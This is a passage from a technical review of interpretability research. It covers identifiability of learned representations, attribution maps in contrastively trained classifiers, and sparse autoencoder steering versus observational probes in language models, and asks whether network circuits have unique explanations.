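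A classifier might meet one premise of the theorem without any contrastive training. In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) prove that at the global optimum of cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, the representation just before a classifier's final layer recovers the latent factors up to a linear map. They assume that the factors lie on a sphere, that each class has a bell-shaped distribution around its own centre, that the centres are numerous and well spread out, and that the mixing function is injective.

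This result is about what the representation contains. The linear map may mix all the factors, and ordinary training has no Jacobian penalty to preserve the zero pattern. The final layer can also ignore a factor that the representation contains. Reizinger and colleagues find that linear recovery does not require meaningful labels, and their first theorem covers training in which every sample has its own label. Since the representation would be equally good under arbitrary labels, it cannot by itself explain why a network chose one label over another.

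### Attribution in contrastively trained classifiers

Evidence that contrastive training improves ordinary attribution maps would be another reason for optimism. In *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with cross-entropy and with two contrastive losses. The supervised contrastive loss pulls together all images of the same class and pushes images of different classes apart. The triplet loss compares each image with one image of the same class and one of another. Since neither contrastive loss produces class scores, Arrighi and colleagues froze the trained network and added a linear classifier.

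They explained the predictions with Grad-CAM, which works on the network's last convolutional layer. It weights each channel of that layer by the average gradient of the class score, adds up the weighted channels, and keeps the positive part as a heat map. The table gives averages over five training runs on CIFAR10 and on ImageNet-S50, a set of larger photographs from 50 classes.

| Measure | Better | CIFAR10: cross-entropy | Contrastive | Triplet | ImageNet-S50: cross-entropy | Contrastive | Triplet |
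|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Lower | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Continuity | Higher | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Contrastivity | Lower | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Complexity | Lower | 6.81 | 6.39 | 6.71 | 10.20 | 9.70 | 10.07 |
| Accuracy (%) | Higher | 95.3 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 89.2 | 85.9 | 82.6 |

Faithfulness here is the area under the curve of the network's output as the software removes pixels in order of attribution, so a fast drop in output gives a low value. Continuity is the similarity between the maps of an image and of a slightly noisy copy. Contrastivity is the similarity between the maps for two different classes, and complexity measures how spread out a map is. The supervised contrastive loss had the best faithfulness and complexity on both datasets and clearly the best continuity on ImageNet-S50, but its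 maps differed least between classes. The triplet loss was less faithful than cross-entropy on ImageNet-S50.

The better faithfulness is hard to attribute to the maps themselves. Arrighi and colleagues point out that contrastively trained networks handle unfamiliar inputs better, so removing pixels may be a more reliable test for them. A network whose output drops quickly when it loses any pixels also gets a low area whatever its map, and removing pixels in random order would measure this effect. The contrastive networks also trained on more strongly altered images and, on CIFAR10, for 500 passes through the data instead of 200. Arrighi and colleagues also compared the maps with outlines of the objects. They call these results too noisy for any conclusion, although their closing paragraph lists agreement with the outlines among the advantages of contrastive training.

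This study does not test identifiability. It trained the networks without a Jacobian penalty, did not invert a Jacobian, and used photographs for which J_g is unknown. It gives some support for using the supervised contrastive loss to get compact and stable heat maps.

### Activations in place of neurons

The hope in the xCEBRA abstract is more plausible if a network's activations replace the recorded neurons. The observations x would then be the activations of one layer as a language model reads a text, with one time step per token (a word or part of a word). The latent factors z might be the topic, the tone and whether a quotation is open, and the map would show which units respond to which factor. Activations have some advantages over brain recordings, since researchers can record every unit without measurement noise and there is plenty of text. But the theorem's assumptions would still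 have to hold.

One of them is injective mixing. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer language model with smooth components almost surely maps different prompts to different internal states, before and after training. In billions of comparisons on six models, the researchers found no two prompts with the same state. Injectivity helps with recovering factors, because activations that determine the prompt also determine anything fixed by the prompt, such as its topic.

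However, x = g(z) also requires equal factors to give equal activations. By this theorem, two prompts with the same topic and tone but different words have different activations. So either z includes everything that distinguishes one prompt from another, or the remaining differences act as noise, which Theorem 2 does not cover. Prompts of limited length also form a finite set, while Schneider and colleagues assume that the factors fill a convex region or a sphere. A researcher would have to assume that meaningful factors vary continuously between the available prompts, since otherwise J_g does not exist.

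The assumption that each factor changes independently of the others looks less plausible, because in language an open quotation makes the first person more likely and some concepts exclude others. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that the intrinsic dimension of two language models' activations, roughly how many numbers it takes to describe the activations, grows steadily with position in the text. The correlation between two activations depends on where they are in the text as well as on how far apart they are. Up to 80 percent of the variance in activations at one token lies in directions spanned by the activations at the previous 500 tokens.

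Lubana and colleagues apply these findings to sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, from the thousands it has learned. They show that the sparse autoencoder's training objective treats tokens as independent. Contrastive training relies on dependence on context, so that finding is not a problem for it. But a growing dimension and changing correlations conflict with the assumption of a fixed number of factors that follow the same rule at every step.

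The researcher also has to know that rule, at least roughly. In xCEBRA, the rule is that a factor's next value is most likely to be close to its current one. This may be reasonable for a topic, but in grammar the next value is often different from the current one. After "the", for example, a noun is far more likely than another article.

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, replace these assumptions with others that suit language better. Concepts may influence each other within a token and from one token to the next, but the mixing and the influences must be linear. Each concept needs its own independent noise, and earlier concepts must change the distribution of later ones in enough different ways. The network of influences must also be sparse enough that no concept has a neighbour linked to all its other neighbours.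 Under these conditions, the data determine each concept up to order and scale, which is more than the block-wise recovery of xCEBRA.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that language models are nonlinear but argue that assuming linearity is a workable start. They note that existing nonlinear methods typically handle dozens or hundreds of concepts, while language models require thousands. The main synthetic tests of xCEBRA used at most nine latent dimensions. The method Song and colleagues propose learns an invertible linear map, so it allows no more concepts than there are units, whereas sparse autoencoders typically use many more features than units.

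Even if every assumption held, a guarantee about zeros might be of little use. If the mixing is linear, each column of J_g is the direction in which one concept moves the activations. Unless concepts align with individual units, a typical direction has no zero entries, and a correct map would link every unit to every concept.

### From observed activations to interventions

A map of what the activations respond to also does not show whether the network uses that response. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) studies this question for sparse autoencoder features. Researchers usually find the features behind a behaviour by observation, for instance by correlating a feature's activity with the model's answers. They then intervene by steering, which adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations, or by ablation, which sets the feature's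 activity to zero.

An intervention that changes a network's activations H by Δ also changes an output F(H), such as the log-probability of the right answer. To first order, its effect on the output is the average over prompts of Δ · ∇F(H). Guo and colleagues prove that observed activations and outputs need not determine this effect. Let V be the set of directions spanned by differences between observed activations. If the average Δ has a component outside V, one can change the effect without changing any observed output by adding to F a linear function that is zero on every observed activation and has any desired slope along that component.

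Suppose two prompts have the activations (1, 0) and (3, 0), and steering adds 1 to the second coordinate. Adding t times the second coordinate to F leaves both outputs unchanged but changes the effect of steering by t. Since t can be any number, these two outputs are consistent with any steering effect. The proposition extends the argument of Anders and colleagues from a classifier's inputs to activations, and it assumes that the set of possible output functions allows these additions. Limiting how fast the gradient changes would not rule them out, because the added function is linear.

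The proposition applies to any statistic computed from observed activations and outputs, so it would also apply to an xCEBRA map of the activations. How much of a real intervention lies outside V depends on the data. Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, whose activations can span no more than ten directions. Nearly all of a typical steering change lay outside those directions. This does not show that activations across all texts are confined to so few directions.

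For a model with open weights, the gradient supplies the missing information. Guo and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with a sparse autoencoder at one layer. The eleven tasks covered facts such as capitals and birthplaces, word puzzles, patterns within the prompt, and arithmetic. They used 7,063 prompts to choose features and 1,755 others to measure effects. For comparison, they fitted an observational probe, a straight line that predicts the output from a feature's activity at the last token.

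The sign columns show how often each method correctly predicted the direction of the change when Guo and colleagues ablated a single feature. For steering, the last column gives the median ratio of the gradient's predicted effect to the probe's slope.

| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Gradient effect relative to probe slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 4.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 3.2% |
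| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 3.2% |

The gradient's success is informative because ablation is a finite change and the gradient describes only infinitesimal ones. The probe's scores are below the 50 percent expected from a coin toss, but this doesn't necessarily mean that it usually predicts the wrong direction, because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as a wrong sign. A probe that reads only the last token predicts zero change for a feature that is active only at earlier tokens. In a further analysis, averaging over positions mostly fixed this, but the probes still overstated the effects.

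Part of the error resembles the thermometer example. In a case given by Guo and colleagues, two activations are always equal, the output uses only the second, and the probe is on the first. The probe predicts that raising the first activation by 1 raises the output by 1, but the true effect is zero. Their second theorem-level result is an exact formula for the difference between the two predictions. It shows that the rest of the error comes from curvature in the network's response and, for ablation, from changes that are largest on the prompts where the network is most or least sensitive.

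The gradient is exact for an infinitesimal change, but its accuracy for a larger change has to be checked by making that change. When features were steered by as much as their highest observed activity, the gradient still gave the right sign for nearly all of them. At five times that strength, the actual rate of change differed from the gradient by more than half for most features.

### Whether a network has one explanation

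Many researchers want an explanation to go beyond the effect of one intervention and identify a simple algorithm inside the network, along with the circuit (the subset of units and connections) that carries it out. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* counted the candidate circuits and interpretations in a network with two hidden layers of three units, trained to compute the logical function XOR. In that network, 85 circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly on their own, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

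Choosing the smallest circuit did not resolve the ambiguity. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of candidates, but using more than about four functions did not reduce it further.

Many different circuits can carry out the same computation, though. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of tokens, and the researchers varied how common the tokens were. The circuits had different connections, but connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In all models except the smallest, a core shared by most groups retained at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. When the researchers trained small networks to follow two different rules, the same tests did detect a difference.

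Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested groups of 12 neurons in small language models on two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Replacing the neurons' activity with their activity on the first step alone often changed the answer from Scar to Simba. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. For some of the questions whose answer the full group changed, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too. This was true of 3 of 10 such questions for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for a third. The study is small, and it identified these pairs from the scores of the two answers without checking the generated text.

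In Yavuz's other experiment, which used questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent. Giving the same neurons their values from other questions had almost no effect, because their activity hardly varied between questions. Whether these neurons "matter" therefore depends on the intervention, but each intervention has a definite effect on this network. Similarly, several descriptions of the alarm's mechanism may be acceptable, but only a fault in thermometer 1 can silence the alarm.
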